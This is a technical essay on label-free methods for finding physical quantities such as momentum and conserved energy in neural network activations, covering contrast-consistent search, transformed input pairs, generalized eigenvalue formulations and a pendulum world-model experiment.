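Researchers use transformed inputs to test large models, mostly as controls. They often test V-JEPA, a video network that learns by predicting its own internal representation of missing parts of a clip. Researchers call its prediction error "surprise". Surprise is higher for physically impossible events, but many of these events, such as an object jumping from one place to another, also contain unusual motion.

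To separate the two explanations, Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod (2026) flipped videos left to right, flipped them upside down, and played them backwards (*Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, a poster at the Vision Sciences Society's annual meeting). All three changes preserve the low-level statistics of motion. A left-right flip keeps a physical event plausible, while the other two should make events that involve gravity or momentum implausible. On GRASP, a set of synthetic videos, left-right flips caused no surprise in V-JEPA and the other two changes did, as expected. On IntPhys, another synthetic set, the results were reversed.

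The IntPhys result calls for caution in the search for momentum, because the network's response depended on something other than the physics. The GRASP result is also hard to interpret. Reversed motion still obeys the laws of frictionless mechanics, even with gravity, so a ball thrown upward and filmed in reverse rises and falls normally. Surprise at a reversed video therefore shows sensitivity to friction, energy lost in impacts or unusual starting conditions, and not necessarily to momentum.

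*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) measured the similarity between a network's activations for a clip and for the same clip reversed, where 1 means that they point the same way. On one dataset of short clips, the similarity was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2 and 0.85 for VideoPrism, a network trained with a different objective. On a second dataset, the values were 0.37 and 0.85. V-JEPA 2 is clearly more sensitive to the order of events, but this doesn't show that it represents velocity. Reversal also changes which frame appears at each moment, so activations that tracked only position would change too. Finding velocity requires identifying a particular direction in the activations that changes sign under reversal, which an overall similarity cannot reveal.

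Some controls destroy the motion entirely. In *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (June 2026), Punzo, Caselli and colleagues trained probes on the activations of six video models to distinguish possible from impossible events. They then tested the probes on clips with shuffled frames and on clips made of one repeated frame. One of their benchmarks, IntPhys2, groups clips into scenes with two possible and two impossible events. A probe gets a scene right only if it rates both possible clips above both impossible ones, which random guessing would do one time in six.

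For one model, V-JEPA 2.1, shuffling the frames did not change the scores of two of the three kinds of probe. A linear probe scored 35.3% with or without shuffling, and a more flexible probe that could combine information across frames scored 60.8% both times. These scores represent 18 and 31 correct answers out of only 51 scenes, and the probes may not have got the same scenes right each time. Repeating a single frame lowered the scores by 25.5 and 45.1 points, so the probes needed several frames but apparently not their order. On the other benchmark, which uses pairs of very similar videos, shuffling lowered the same two probes' scores by 15.0 and 13.8 points.

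Both controls also apply to momentum. A clip made of one repeated frame shows balls at rest, so a momentum variable should be zero. There is no exact rule for how momentum should change when more than two frames are shuffled, but a candidate variable that has the same value before and after shuffling is not tracking velocity and cannot be momentum.

The study closest to the proposed search is Buehler (2026), *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model*, which examined how Google's open language model Gemma represents laws about materials. In an initial comparison of 72 prompts, the model's activations seemed to group by physical mechanism, but a closer check found that simple comparisons between numbers explained the grouping equally well.

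Buehler then used pairs of prompts that differed only in the direction of a physical input, such as an increase instead of a decrease, to test whether the activations moved in the direction that the law implied. A law is direct if the output rises with the input, as a spring's force rises with its stretch, and inverse if the output falls as the input rises. Across 60 relations, the movements put direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order. They had the correct direction for 39 of the 40 direct or inverse laws, while control pairs that tested for effects of wording scored near chance.

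This is good evidence that comparing transformed pairs can reveal structure that is hard to see in individual states. It is weaker evidence that the model knew the physics, because the prompts supplied the laws. The test also checked only the direction in which the activations moved, not how far, so a distorted version of the quantity could pass it, just as one could satisfy the sign rules for momentum.

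## Searching activations with transformed pairs

A label-free search for momentum can take its procedure from contrast-consistent search, with reversed motion in place of negated statements.

### How contrast-consistent search works

Burns and colleagues take yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" and write each one twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". They run both texts through the model and record its activations at the end of each.

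The two texts differ in truth, but they also end in different words, so a direction that depends only on the last word would give opposite values on every pair. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each one, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes any fixed difference between the two groups. The differences that remain vary from question to question, as does which text is true.

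A probe turns each text's activations into a probability by taking a weighted sum and squeezing it into the range from 0 to 1. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, the search looks for the weights that minimize the average of

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, so a probe could minimise it by always outputting 0.5. The confidence term, on the right, is zero when either probability is 0, so a probe could minimise it by always outputting 0. The sum of the two terms is low only when one probability is near 1 and the other is near 0. The loss is 0.01 for probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 when both are 0.5, and 1 when both are 0.

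Neither term determines which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both readings and kept the better one.

Using a rule about pairs and no labels, the method answered 71.2% correctly on average across ten sets of questions. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, scored 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels on the same activations scored 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one. In the model this affected most, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the method's accuracy stayed above 80%.

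### Building a partner with the opposite momentum

If a network takes frames as input, each input's partner must end at the same moment but show the opposite motion. For an input of three frames ending at time t, the partner is the frames at t+2, t+1 and t, in that order.

Reversing the three frames the network already has gives the momentum at the wrong moment, because the reversed sequence ends at the earliest frame of the original and so shows the objects as they were moving then. In the collision from the first section, the light ball has mass 1 and is at positions 1, 3 and 0.5 at times 0, 1 and 2. It hits the heavy ball at time 1 and then moves left at 2.5, reaching −2 and −4.5 at times 3 and 4.

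| Frames the network receives | Light ball's positions | Its momentum at the last frame |
|---|---|---|
| Original, ending at time 2 | 1, 3, 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Following frames, played backwards | −4.5, −2, 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Preceding frames, played backwards | 0.5, 3, 1 | −2 |

The two momenta sum to zero with the correct partner but to −4.5 with the wrong one, so the search would reject a direction that tracked the ball's momentum perfectly. The mistake is easy to miss when testing total momentum, which is the same at times 0 and 2 and so reverses correctly with either partner.

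*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) uses the simulator to build such pairs for testing world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. It keeps the objects' positions the same in two states, gives the objects velocity v in one and −v in the other, and runs the dynamics backwards from each state to produce the earlier frames. The final frames of the two inputs are identical to the pixel, so a network can tell the inputs apart only by using earlier frames. The same code worked for physically different environments. The study's velocity probes use labels, however, so it shows how to make pairs but is not an example of a label-free search.

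The experimenter can check how well the network handles a recording played backwards, because the correct next frame is the one at time t − 1, which is already in the recording. If the network predicts that frame much worse than it predicts ordinary ones, reversed input is unfamiliar to it, and its activations on that input may not follow any rule.

The simulator's integrator can cause this problem even without friction. With time steps of length h, the semi-implicit rule produces positions that satisfy xₙ₊₁ − 2xₙ + xₙ₋₁ = h²a(xₙ), where a(xₙ) is the acceleration at the middle frame. Swapping the outer two frames leaves this equation unchanged, so the same simulator could have produced the reversed sequence. Explicit Euler uses the acceleration at the earliest frame instead, which breaks the symmetry. For the ball on a spring with h = 0.1, the energy grows by 1% per step forwards and shrinks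 by about 1% per step in reverse, so a network could learn to tell the two apart.

### Turning the rule into an eigenvalue problem

The experimenter runs both states in every pair through the network and records the activations at the same place each time, such as the recurrent state after the last frame. As in contrast-consistent search, the experimenter then subtracts the average over all the original states from each original's activations, and the average over all the partners from each partner's. Let h and h′ be the resulting activations for a state and its partner. If a direction w tracks momentum, w·h and w·h′ sum to zero.

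To rule out directions whose values hardly vary, the search minimizes the size of the sum relative to the total variance:

R(w) = average of (w·h + w·h′)² ÷ average of [(w·h)² + (w·h′)²]

R is 0 if the two values are opposite in every pair, 1 if they are unrelated and 2 if they are always equal.

Finding the best w takes no trial and error. Let S be the square table of numbers whose entry in row j and column k is the average product of the jth and kth entries of h + h′. Let T be the same table for h plus the same table for h′. Then R(w) = wᵀSw ÷ wᵀTw, and setting its slopes to zero gives

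S w = λ T w

This is a generalized eigenvalue problem, which standard software solves exactly. A layer with 256 activations has 256 solutions, each a direction w with an eigenvalue λ equal to its R. The directions with λ near 0 are the ones that reverse.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, derived the same equation for contrast-consistent search after testing its two terms separately. On five datasets where the full method reached 87 to 100% accuracy, the consistency term alone reached only 60 to 70%, and blocking the trivial solution of always answering 0.5 by other means did not close the gap. The confidence term alone reached 81 to 100%. They concluded that the confidence term not only excludes the trivial solution but also steers the search towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Dividing by the variance keeps the useful part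 of this effect without favouring the largest features.

Schouten and Bloem's eigenvalue method matched contrast-consistent search on the datasets where the latter was reliable. On the others, contrast-consistent search gave different results from different random starting weights, and the eigenvalue method, which has no random start, scored between the best and worst of those runs. Schouten and Bloem also tried maximizing the difference between the halves instead of minimizing the sum, and found the same directions. This is because (a + b)² + (a − b)² = 2(a² + b²), so the two ratios always add up to 2, and minimizing one maximizes the other.

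The exact solution can still be worthless if there are too few pairs. With 256 activations and 200 pairs, the condition w·(h + h′) = 0 gives 200 equations in 256 unknowns, so at least 56 independent directions satisfy it perfectly, even if the activations are noise. The experimenter needs many more pairs than activations and should measure R again on trajectories not used in the search. Discarding combinations of activations that barely vary also helps, because their R is close to zero divided by zero.

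### A worked example with three activations

Suppose a layer has three activations, x + v, x + p and v + p, where x is a ball's position, v its velocity and p its momentum. The table gives the values for the heavy ball, with mass 3, position 4 and velocity −1. The last three columns show directions that recover x, v and p separately. For example, adding the second and third activations, subtracting the first and halving the result gives the momentum.

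| Input | x + v | x + p | v + p | Position direction | Velocity direction | Momentum direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | −1 | −3 |
| Reversed | 5 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Mass doubled | 3 | −2 | −7 | 4 | −1 | −6 |

Reversal keeps x and changes the signs of v and p, so the activations of any state and its partner sum to (2x, 2x, 0). Projecting this sum onto a direction with weights (a, b, c) gives 2x(a + b), which is zero for every state only if b = −a. The directions that satisfy this condition form a two-dimensional space, and each gives a mixture of velocity and momentum. For example, the weights (−1, 1, 0) give p − v, and (0, 0, 1) give v + p. Solving the eigenvalue problem gives λ = 0 for two arbitrary directions in this space and λ = 2 for position.

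Doubling the mass at fixed velocity isolates momentum. A direction in the remaining space has the value αv + βp for some numbers α and β. Doubling the mass changes this value to αv + 2βp, whereas a quantity proportional to mass would become 2αv + 2βp. These are equal for every state only if α = 0, which leaves only momentum.

In this small layer, the mass rule alone would have been enough. A real layer is likely to hold mass and kinetic energy, which also double, and reversal excludes them.

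Real activations also contain constant offsets, so a number read from them does not exactly double when the mass doubles. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using four inputs for each state: the original, its reversal, and the same two with the mass doubled. Subtracting each reversed input's activations from those of its unreversed partner cancels the offset. The difference for the doubled mass should then be twice the difference for the original mass. The squared deviation from this rule is added to the squared sum in the numerator of R, and the result is still an eigenvalue problem.

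Schouten and Bloem solved a problem of this kind for language. They wrote each statement about which country a city is in four ways, with the right or wrong country and with or without a negation. The first direction they found separated true statements from false ones. The second separated statements by whether they named the right country, and the third by whether they contained a negation.

In a real network no λ will be exactly 0, so the experimenter has to decide how many directions count. Schouten and Bloem suggest looking for a gap in the values, since a dataset that isolates one feature should give one value that stands out. One of their datasets, which asks for the more likely cause or effect of an event, gave two values that stood out. The first direction tracked whether the answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second direction identified the right answer 70% of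 the time, slightly better than the best run of contrast-consistent search. An experimenter looking for momentum should therefore examine every direction with a low λ.

### The objection that anything can pass

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the rules of contrast-consistent search do not single out truth. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether the question contains the letter q, a probe can give 1 to the "Yes" text and 0 to the "No" text when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always sum to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero, as they would be for a perfect detector of truth. They also proved that for any probe, there is another that reports an arbitrary property instead and has exactly the same loss.

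The proofs show that such probes exist, but Farquhar and colleagues note that a weighted sum of activations may be unable to express them. Their experiments show that the problem arises in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and tested whether methods that use no labels could tell positive reviews from negative ones. The methods did no better than chance. Two simpler label-free methods detected the added word instead, as did many runs of contrast-consistent search.

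In another test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the searches recovered Alice's opinion instead of the review's. Farquhar and colleagues noted that the direction found may only have reflected whether Alice's opinion matched the proposed answer. They concluded that these methods find whatever feature is most prominent.

The sign rule for momentum is just as permissive. For any function g of the input, the value of g on the original input minus its value on the reversed input changes sign under reversal. One such quantity equals the ball's position when the ball moves right and minus its position when the ball moves left, and it has nothing to do with momentum beyond sharing its sign rule.

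One possible repair is to remove prominent features before the search. Subtracting each half's average removes the most prominent difference between the halves, but the next most prominent difference may still not be the one sought. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito et al., 2024) addresses this by sorting the activations into clusters and normalizing each cluster separately, which improved accuracy in several settings. This should work well against a planted word, since the texts that contain it are likely to form a cluster. It would not remove velocity, which a physics network is likely to represent but whose values do not form clusters.

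Adding rules is a better repair for momentum, because momentum is continuous and the rules specify how much it must change. Suppose a candidate f depends on one ball's position x, velocity v and mass m. Multiplying the mass by k must multiply f by k, so f is m times some function of x and v. Adding u to the velocity must add a fixed multiple of mu to f, so that function is cv, where c is a constant, plus a part that depends only on x. Reversing the velocity must change the sign of f, so the part that depends on x is zero. Therefore f = cmv, which is momentum in an unknown unit.

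Boosts and mass changes link each state of the ball to many others, so a probe's value for one state determines its values for the rest. Truth has no comparable set of transformations. Negation links a statement only to its own negation, so a probe can label each pair independently of the others.

When there are two balls, the search requires one more kind of pair, because the light ball's mass times the heavy ball's velocity passes all three of these rules. In this pair, only the heavy ball changes and the candidate must stay the same, which excludes that product.

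Two of the other criticisms in Farquhar and colleagues' study are weaker in mechanics. They found that small changes to the prompt's wording altered the results, with no principled way to choose the wording, whereas we know in advance how momentum should change under each transformation. They also expect language models to represent the beliefs of many different people, each as consistent as the model's own. The nearest equivalent in mechanics is momentum as different observers would measure it. For example, a network might store each ball's momentum relative to the centre of mass, but a boost leaves that unchanged while changing the ball's ordinary momentum, so we can use boosts to distinguish them.

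The answer is still partial. The rules identify a function of the input, but the search tests them on a limited range of states and allows some error. For velocities up to 0.5, the sine of the velocity is within about 4% of the velocity, so a search on slow balls could not distinguish the two. The rules also do not show that training put the quantity in the network, so the search should be repeated on its untrained copy and on the raw input. In the raw input, the difference between the last two positions very nearly passes the reversal test.

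Work on language models suggests that extra rules may not help. Kaklamanos listed, as one possible extension, requiring the probe to give the same value to different wordings of a statement. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, included a term for this in VINC-S, a method that also reduces to an eigenvalue problem. The test used models that give wrong answers when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Probes were trained on easy questions without Bob, then tested on whether they could identify right answers to hard questions that included him.

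On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best settings scored 0.648 and an earlier label-free method scored 0.611. Averaged over all layers, the rule that a statement and its negation should have opposite values hurt performance, while favouring directions with high variance improved it. Experimenters looking for momentum can check for the same problem by comparing the direction they find with the direction along which pair differences vary most, which is computed without the momentum rules. If the two are nearly the same, the rules contributed little.

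Sanz (2026) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Symmetries* that no label-free method is guaranteed to recover the factors behind a dataset unless the researcher builds in some assumptions. Transformed pairs supply such assumptions, and these are unusually safe because they follow from the definition of momentum.

### How friction creates a false match

Friction lets a network tell forward input from reversed input, because a sliding ball slows down in one and speeds up in the other. The network could therefore have a direction whose value is 1 on every original and −1 on every reversed partner, which would pass the reversal test without representing momentum. It is like a direction that only distinguishes "Yes" from "No". Subtracting the originals' average from each original and the partners' average from each partner removes it.

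A version of it remains after the subtraction. Suppose a drag force of 0.1 times the velocity acts on a ball of mass 1. At speeds of 1, 2 and 3, the ball's kinetic energy changes at rates of −0.1, −0.4 and −0.9. In the reversed frames, the rates are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. Subtracting each half's average leaves 0.37, 0.07 and −0.43 for the original frames and exactly the opposite values for the reversed ones. A direction that tracks the rate of energy loss therefore gets a perfect score of 0.

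Networks can learn to use this kind of quantity without being instructed to. In *Machine learning the thermodynamic arrow of time* (2019), networks learned to judge whether simulated trajectories ran forwards or backwards. Analysis of the trained networks suggested that they relied on the rate of change of the system's energy function, and therefore on the work done on the system.

*DisMo* (2025) reports a similar result for a video model that represents motion separately from appearance. On a two-dimensional map of the model's activations, forward and reversed clips of someone diving into a pool formed separate groups, while forward and reversed clips of push-ups did not. V-JEPA's activations showed no separation for either action, though a two-dimensional map can easily hide a change of sign along a single direction.

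*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* did find a time-related direction in its successor, V-JEPA 2, which separates "pushing" from "pulling". A push played in reverse looks like a pull, so this direction would also change sign under reversal. But it describes the interaction between two objects and would be the same for pushes to the left and right.

Reflection reveals both false matches. A ball that slows down while moving right also slows down in the mirror image, where it moves left, so its momentum changes sign but its rate of energy loss does not.

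If the simulation must include friction, the experimenter can do without reversed input. Reflection, shifts and mass changes together exclude position, velocity and ordinary drag. Sliding friction on a floor still passes all three tests because it is proportional to weight. Doubling the speed distinguishes it from momentum, since momentum doubles and sliding friction doesn't change.

### The search for value in Pong

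Dumas, Laurito, Hänni and colleagues adapted contrast-consistent search to agents trained to play the video game Pong. Each agent had one network that chose moves and another, the critic, that estimated how well the game was going. Pong is zero-sum, so the value of a situation to one player is minus its value to the opponent. Each pair therefore consisted of the same moment of play from the two players' points of view. As in the search for momentum, the two values in each pair had to sum to zero, and a second term rewarded values far from zero.

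In the critic's last layer, the search found a direction that looked like value, at least for some weightings of the second term. In the move-choosing network and in early layers, it instead found directions that tracked which side the ball was on or approaching. Both quantities change sign when the players swap viewpoints, and both were much more prominent than value. A probe trained on the critic's estimates did find value in the move-choosing network, so the label-free search had missed it there.

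This result is exploratory. Dumas and colleagues judged the probes by watching animations of games, calculated no scores, and never properly tested their normalization. The critic also rated most situations as even until the ball had passed a player, which left little information about value for the probes to find. Even so, the probes failed in the way Farquhar and colleagues would predict, because the search used only one transformation and several obvious quantities obey it.

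A commenter on the post suggested constructing Pong situations in which the paddle misses the ball by increasing distances, to see whether the candidate responds like an expected score. Like doubling the mass, this would test the amount of change and not only its sign.

### How activations respond to rotation

All of this assumes that an ordinary network's activations respond to transformations in an orderly way. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026) measured this for rotations and mirror images in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*. They mainly studied PET, a transformer-based network that predicts the energy, forces and internal stress of a material from the positions of its atoms. PET's design doesn't ensure that a predicted force turns when the material turns, so the network has to learn this from randomly rotated training examples.

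Researchers tested PET's output by rotating the input, rotating the prediction back and comparing the results over many rotations. A network that had learned the symmetry perfectly would give the same answer every time. The median spread was 10% of the prediction error for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress. PET had therefore learned the symmetry well but imperfectly, so a real momentum direction in a network's activations will probably also follow its rules only approximately.

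They also calculated how much of a layer's activations changes in each possible way under rotation. The same can be done for reversal. Half the sum of a pair's activations is the part that stays the same, and half the difference is the part that changes sign. For the heavy ball in the worked example, these parts are (4, 4, 0) and (−1, −3, −4). Their squared lengths are 32 and 26, so 45% of the total changes sign. If this share is close to zero in some layer, there is little point in searching that layer for momentum.

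Even before training, rotation left most of the activations in PET's internal layers unchanged. The part that rotates like an arrow, as forces and momentum do, was also present from the start, because the network receives the arrows between neighbouring atoms as input. Finding a direction that responds to rotation in the right way is therefore weak evidence that training created it. For roughly the first 20 passes through the training data, rotation left the force predictions unchanged, and then they abruptly began to rotate like arrows.

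Quantities that a network has to build from several inputs can take longer to appear in its activations. Domina and colleagues trained PET to predict a number that stays the same under rotation but changes sign under reflection, which requires combining at least three vectors. For about 120 epochs the error barely fell, and activations with this behaviour were almost absent. Then the activations appeared and the error fell steeply. Momentum is simpler, the product of mass and velocity, but a network that receives only positions and masses must also build it. It seems sensible to repeat the search at several stages of training, since a quantity that is missing early on may appear later.

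One of their failed runs also shows why the variance term matters. PET could not learn an especially intricate target and ended up predicting values close to zero. This lowered its symmetry error, because predictions of zero satisfy every symmetry rule.

In two dimensions, a quarter turn changes momentum from (pₓ, p_y) to (−p_y, pₓ), so the search needs two directions at once, one for each component. After the turn, the value along the first direction should be minus the original value along the second, and the value along the second should be the original value along the first. Velocity and force follow the same rule, so rotated pairs can't distinguish momentum from them, and the search still needs the mass and reversal pairs.

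### No published run of the momentum search

Nobody appears to have published an attempt at the momentum search that Kaklamanos described in early 2023. That February, Hänni wrote that the team planned to run several of the proposed experiments. The follow-ups its members published, including the Pong study and the work on clusters, are about game-playing agents and language models.

Other researchers have done similar work. *Frozen in a Frame* uses the same kind of pairs but relies on labels to find velocity, Schouten and Bloem use the same equation but apply it to sentences, and Buehler compared pairs of prompts about physical laws in a language model. The worked example above is only arithmetic on three invented activations, so how well the method would work on a trained physics network is an open question. Researchers have made more progress with the other label-free approach, which needs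 no transformed inputs and looks for a quantity that stays constant over time.

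## Searching activations for a quantity that stays constant

In 2023, Hänni proposed searching for a conserved quantity by comparing states from the same trajectory, where it should stay constant, with states from different trajectories, where it should vary. The simulator's ordinary output includes both, so this search needs no reversed or altered inputs.

### The variance ratio

To test a candidate C, the experimenter computes its variance along each trajectory and averages these variances over the trajectories. Dividing by the variance of C over all the states together gives

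ratio(C) = average variance within a trajectory ÷ total variance

The ratio is 0 if C never changes along any trajectory. When the trajectories are equally long, the total variance is the average variance within a trajectory plus the variance of the trajectories' averages, so the ratio cannot exceed 1.

This example uses the collision from the first section and a second one between the same two balls. In the second, the light ball moves at 3 and catches up with the heavy ball, which moves at 1. Afterwards the light ball is at rest and the heavy ball moves at 2. Each collision gives two states, one before and one after.

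| Quantity | First collision | Second collision | Variance within | Total variance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total momentum | −1, −1 | 6, 6 | 0 | 12.25 | 0 |
| Kinetic energy | 3.5, 3.5 | 6, 6 | 0 | 1.56 | 0 |
| Sum of the velocities | 1, −2 | 4, 2 | 1.63 | 4.69 | 0.35 |
| Light ball's momentum | 2, −2.5 | 3, 0 | 3.66 | 4.42 | 0.83 |

As in the search with reversed pairs, the denominator stops the search from lowering a candidate's variance within trajectories just by shrinking the candidate towards zero.

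### Solving for the steadiest combination

A candidate is a weighted sum of terms, which may be activations or products of activations. Let W be the table whose entry in row j and column k is the covariance of terms j and k within a trajectory, averaged over trajectories, and let T be the same table computed over all the states together. For weights a, the ratio is aᵀWa ÷ aᵀTa. This has the same form as the ratio for reversed pairs, so the best weights again come from a generalized eigenvalue problem:

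W a = λ T a

As before, each λ is the ratio for its candidate, so one computation ranks all the candidates from most to least constant.

Products of activations matter because energy is usually not a weighted sum of simple quantities. A ball of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1 has position x = A cos t and velocity v = −A sin t, where A is the amplitude. Any weighted sum of x and v averages zero over a full cycle, whatever A is, so all the variance lies within trajectories and the ratio is 1. If candidates can also include x² and v², the search finds x² + v² = A², whose ratio is 0.

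Twelve activations and their products of up to four factors make 1,819 terms, each with its own weight. Having so many weights raises the risk, already present with reversed pairs, that some combination fits the data by accident.

### A network trained on pendulum video

In *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts*, Bao (August 2026) ran this search on DreamerV3, a published design for a world model with 13.5 million parameters. DreamerV3 normally also learns to choose actions, but Bao trained only the part that predicts video. The training data were 204 clips of a freely swinging simulated pendulum, each with 120 frames of 64 by 64 pixels. The network never received the pendulum's angle, velocity or energy. Bao trained three copies from different random starting weights and kept 52 further clips for the analysis.

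Bao searched DreamerV3's recurrent state after each real frame, keeping only its components along the 12 directions in which it varied most. These 12 numbers and their products made up the 1,819 terms.

The variance ratio does not distinguish the energy E from its square, which is equally constant, so Bao added a second criterion based on Hamilton's equations. In those equations, the rate of change of the state is the gradient of the energy (its slopes with respect to position and momentum) multiplied by a fixed matrix, which swaps the two sets of slopes and changes the sign of one. Bao took the eight steadiest solutions and looked for the combination whose gradient, multiplied by some fixed matrix, best matched the change the network makes to its state in one step. The square of the energy fails this test because its gradient is 2E times that of E, so it would need a different matrix at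 each energy.

Adding the second criterion raised the recovered quantity's correlation with the energy only slightly, from 0.950 with the variance ratio alone to 0.973. Its main effect was to make the three copies agree more closely, reducing the spread between them from 0.035 to 0.008. The match to Hamilton's equations was poor, and it got worse as Bao raised the number of directions from 6 to 12, although the correlation with energy rose from 0.721 to 0.967.

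Bao used the true energy only to score the quantities found in the three trained copies. They correlated with it at 0.967, 0.973 and 0.975, and only about 0.01% of their variance lay within trajectories. The correlations may fall short of 1 partly because Bao scored against the textbook energy, which the simulator does not exactly conserve.

Those correlations are less impressive when compared with the untrained control. Bao ran the same search on six copies with random weights and found correlations from 0.17 to 0.91. Four exceeded 0.7, the success threshold Bao had taken from earlier work on smaller networks. High correlations are easy to get for the pendulum because its energy is essentially the only quantity that is constant along a trajectory and differs between trajectories. If random weights pass on the angle and velocity in scrambled form, a search over 1,819 terms can often construct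 the energy from them.

Training made the result more consistent. The three trained copies fell within 0.008 of one another, while the six untrained copies spanned a range of 0.74. With so few copies, this is only suggestive evidence that training shaped the quantity.

### The damped pendulum

The more convincing control uses a pendulum that loses energy and always comes to rest at the same point. Any continuous function of the state that stays constant along every trajectory must equal its value at that point everywhere. A sound search should therefore find no conserved quantity that differs between trajectories.

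Damping that is too strong makes almost everything look constant, so Bao chose the damping level before training any damped network, using only the simulator's states. Bao took the strongest damping that left trajectories late in the clip at least 25% as spread out as undamped ones. This level removes 17% of the energy per swing and leaves 34% of the spread. Bao then trained three networks on damped video with the same design and training budget.

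| | Undamped networks | Damped networks |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the recovered quantity with energy | 0.967 to 0.975 | 0.018 to 0.090 |
| Share of its variance that lies within trajectories | 0.00007 to 0.00013 | 0.20 to 0.27 |
| Variance ratio of the steadiest solution on held-out data | 0.003 to 0.012 | 0.98 to 0.99 |

The last row also bears on the worry that, with 1,819 weights, a combination could be constant by accident. Such a combination would stop being constant on new data, as happened in the damped networks, but in the undamped networks the combination stayed nearly constant. The control cannot rule out a more complicated conserved quantity in the damped networks, but it shows that the search does not find one in every network.

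### Holding the quantity constant during a rollout

The recovered quantity stayed steady as long as the network received real frames. In a rollout, where the network runs on its own predictions, it began to drift. Bao tested whether stopping the drift would improve the predictions. If z is the list of 12 numbers and C₀ the value of C at the start, the correction at each step is

z ← z − α (C(z) − C₀) ∇C(z) ÷ ‖∇C(z)‖²

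Here ∇C is the list of slopes of C, so the correction moves the state in the direction in which C changes fastest, and α sets how much of the error it removes. Suppose C = x² + v² started at 1 and the rollout has drifted to x = 1.1 and v = 0, where C is 1.21. The slopes are 2.2 and 0, so the full correction (α = 1) reduces x by 0.21 × 2.2 ÷ 4.84, or about 0.095, and brings C back to about 1.01. Bao tried values of α up to 0.4 and did not retrain the network.

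At α = 0.4, the error over 50 predicted frames fell by 2.9%, 3.3% and 3.5% in the three undamped networks. In the damped networks, the same procedure, using whatever quantity the search returned, raised the error by 0.5%. Bao also held 20 random polynomials constant in each undamped network. The median of these 60 trials raised the error by 53.9%, and only 7 lowered it.

All seven came from the third network. In that network, 3 of the 20 random polynomials did better than the recovered quantity over the whole range of α. The best cut the error by 21.9%, compared with 2.9% for the recovered quantity. Bao does not know why. The improvement there is therefore not evidence that the recovered quantity is special.

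Even in the other two, the random polynomials are a weak comparison. A random polynomial changes as the pendulum swings, so holding it at its starting value pushes the state away from where it should be. Almost any steady quantity would do better than that. A harder test would hold another low-ratio candidate constant instead.

Bao also fitted C on the same 52 clips used to measure the improvement. Bao argues that the comparison is still fair because the random polynomials used those clips too, but they were not fitted to them. The gain is only about 3%, so the experiment needs repeating on fresh clips.

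A successful correction also doesn't show that the network computes anything from C. Liao and Cao point out that a conserved quantity is redundant for predicting the next state, because the current state already determines it. Bao's correction could work just by moving the rollout back towards states that a real pendulum could reach.

Wang (2026) points out in *When Do Conservation Laws Survive Learned Representations?* that a model can keep an internal number perfectly constant while the energy of the motion it predicts drifts. Wang therefore converts the model's internal state back into positions and momenta and computes the energy from those. For a pendulum, Wang trained an internal quantity to be constant without any access to the energy, and found afterwards that it predicted this decoded energy with an average R² of about 0.98, compared with about 0 in control runs. Bao scored the rollouts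 by their pixels, so it would be useful to add the same conversion to that experiment.

### Learning a conserved quantity from the trajectories

Other researchers skip the predictor and train a new network on the trajectories to output a conserved quantity. Their results don't show what a predictor computes, because the new network is trained for that purpose. But their methods rely on the same contrast between trajectories, and the results show which quantity this contrast yields when several are possible.

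Wetzel, Melko and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symmetry Invariants and Conserved Quantities by Interpreting Siamese Neural Networks*, used two copies of one network. Each copy reduces a state to a single number, and the pair predicts from the squared difference between their numbers whether the states belong to the same trajectory. For a planet orbiting a star, the training set had 50,000 pairs of states from the same orbit and 50,000 from different orbits. The network classified 97% of new pairs correctly.

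To find out what the network had learned, Wetzel and colleagues fitted polynomials in the planet's position and velocity to the single number it computed. A weighted sum of the inputs explained none of the number's variation, while a polynomial of degree two reached an R² of 0.99. The two dominant terms were −403.71 x·v_y and 402.44 y·v_x, whose sum is about −403 times the planet's angular momentum. The number did not correlate with the planet's energy, which is also conserved.

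Wetzel and colleagues then generated new orbits that all had the same angular momentum, so the network could no longer use it to tell them apart. The network still reached 99% accuracy, now by using the energy. They could not see this from the polynomials at first, because the energy contains one over the distance to the star. Once they added that term to the list, they recovered the energy formula.

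*ConCerNet* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2023) trains a network to minimize a loss close to the variance ratio. For each state, the loss divides the squared differences between the network's output and its outputs for the same trajectory by the squared differences between that output and the outputs for all trajectories, then averages over states. For the planet, the output matched angular momentum with an R² of 0.994 and energy with an R² of 0.858.

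These two figures can both be correct only if energy and angular momentum rose and fell almost together across the 10 trajectories used for scoring. The 0.858 figure is therefore weak evidence that the network had learned anything about energy. When Zhang and colleagues gave the network two outputs, both tended to carry the same quantity. To tell momentum from energy, an experimenter should choose starting states in which the two vary independently.

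Zhang and colleagues also built the learned quantity into a model of the motion. At every moment, they removed the part of the predicted change that would alter the quantity, and they trained the model with this step included. This is a stricter version of Bao's correction. For the planet, the average prediction error fell from 0.794 to 0.140, though both figures varied widely between runs.

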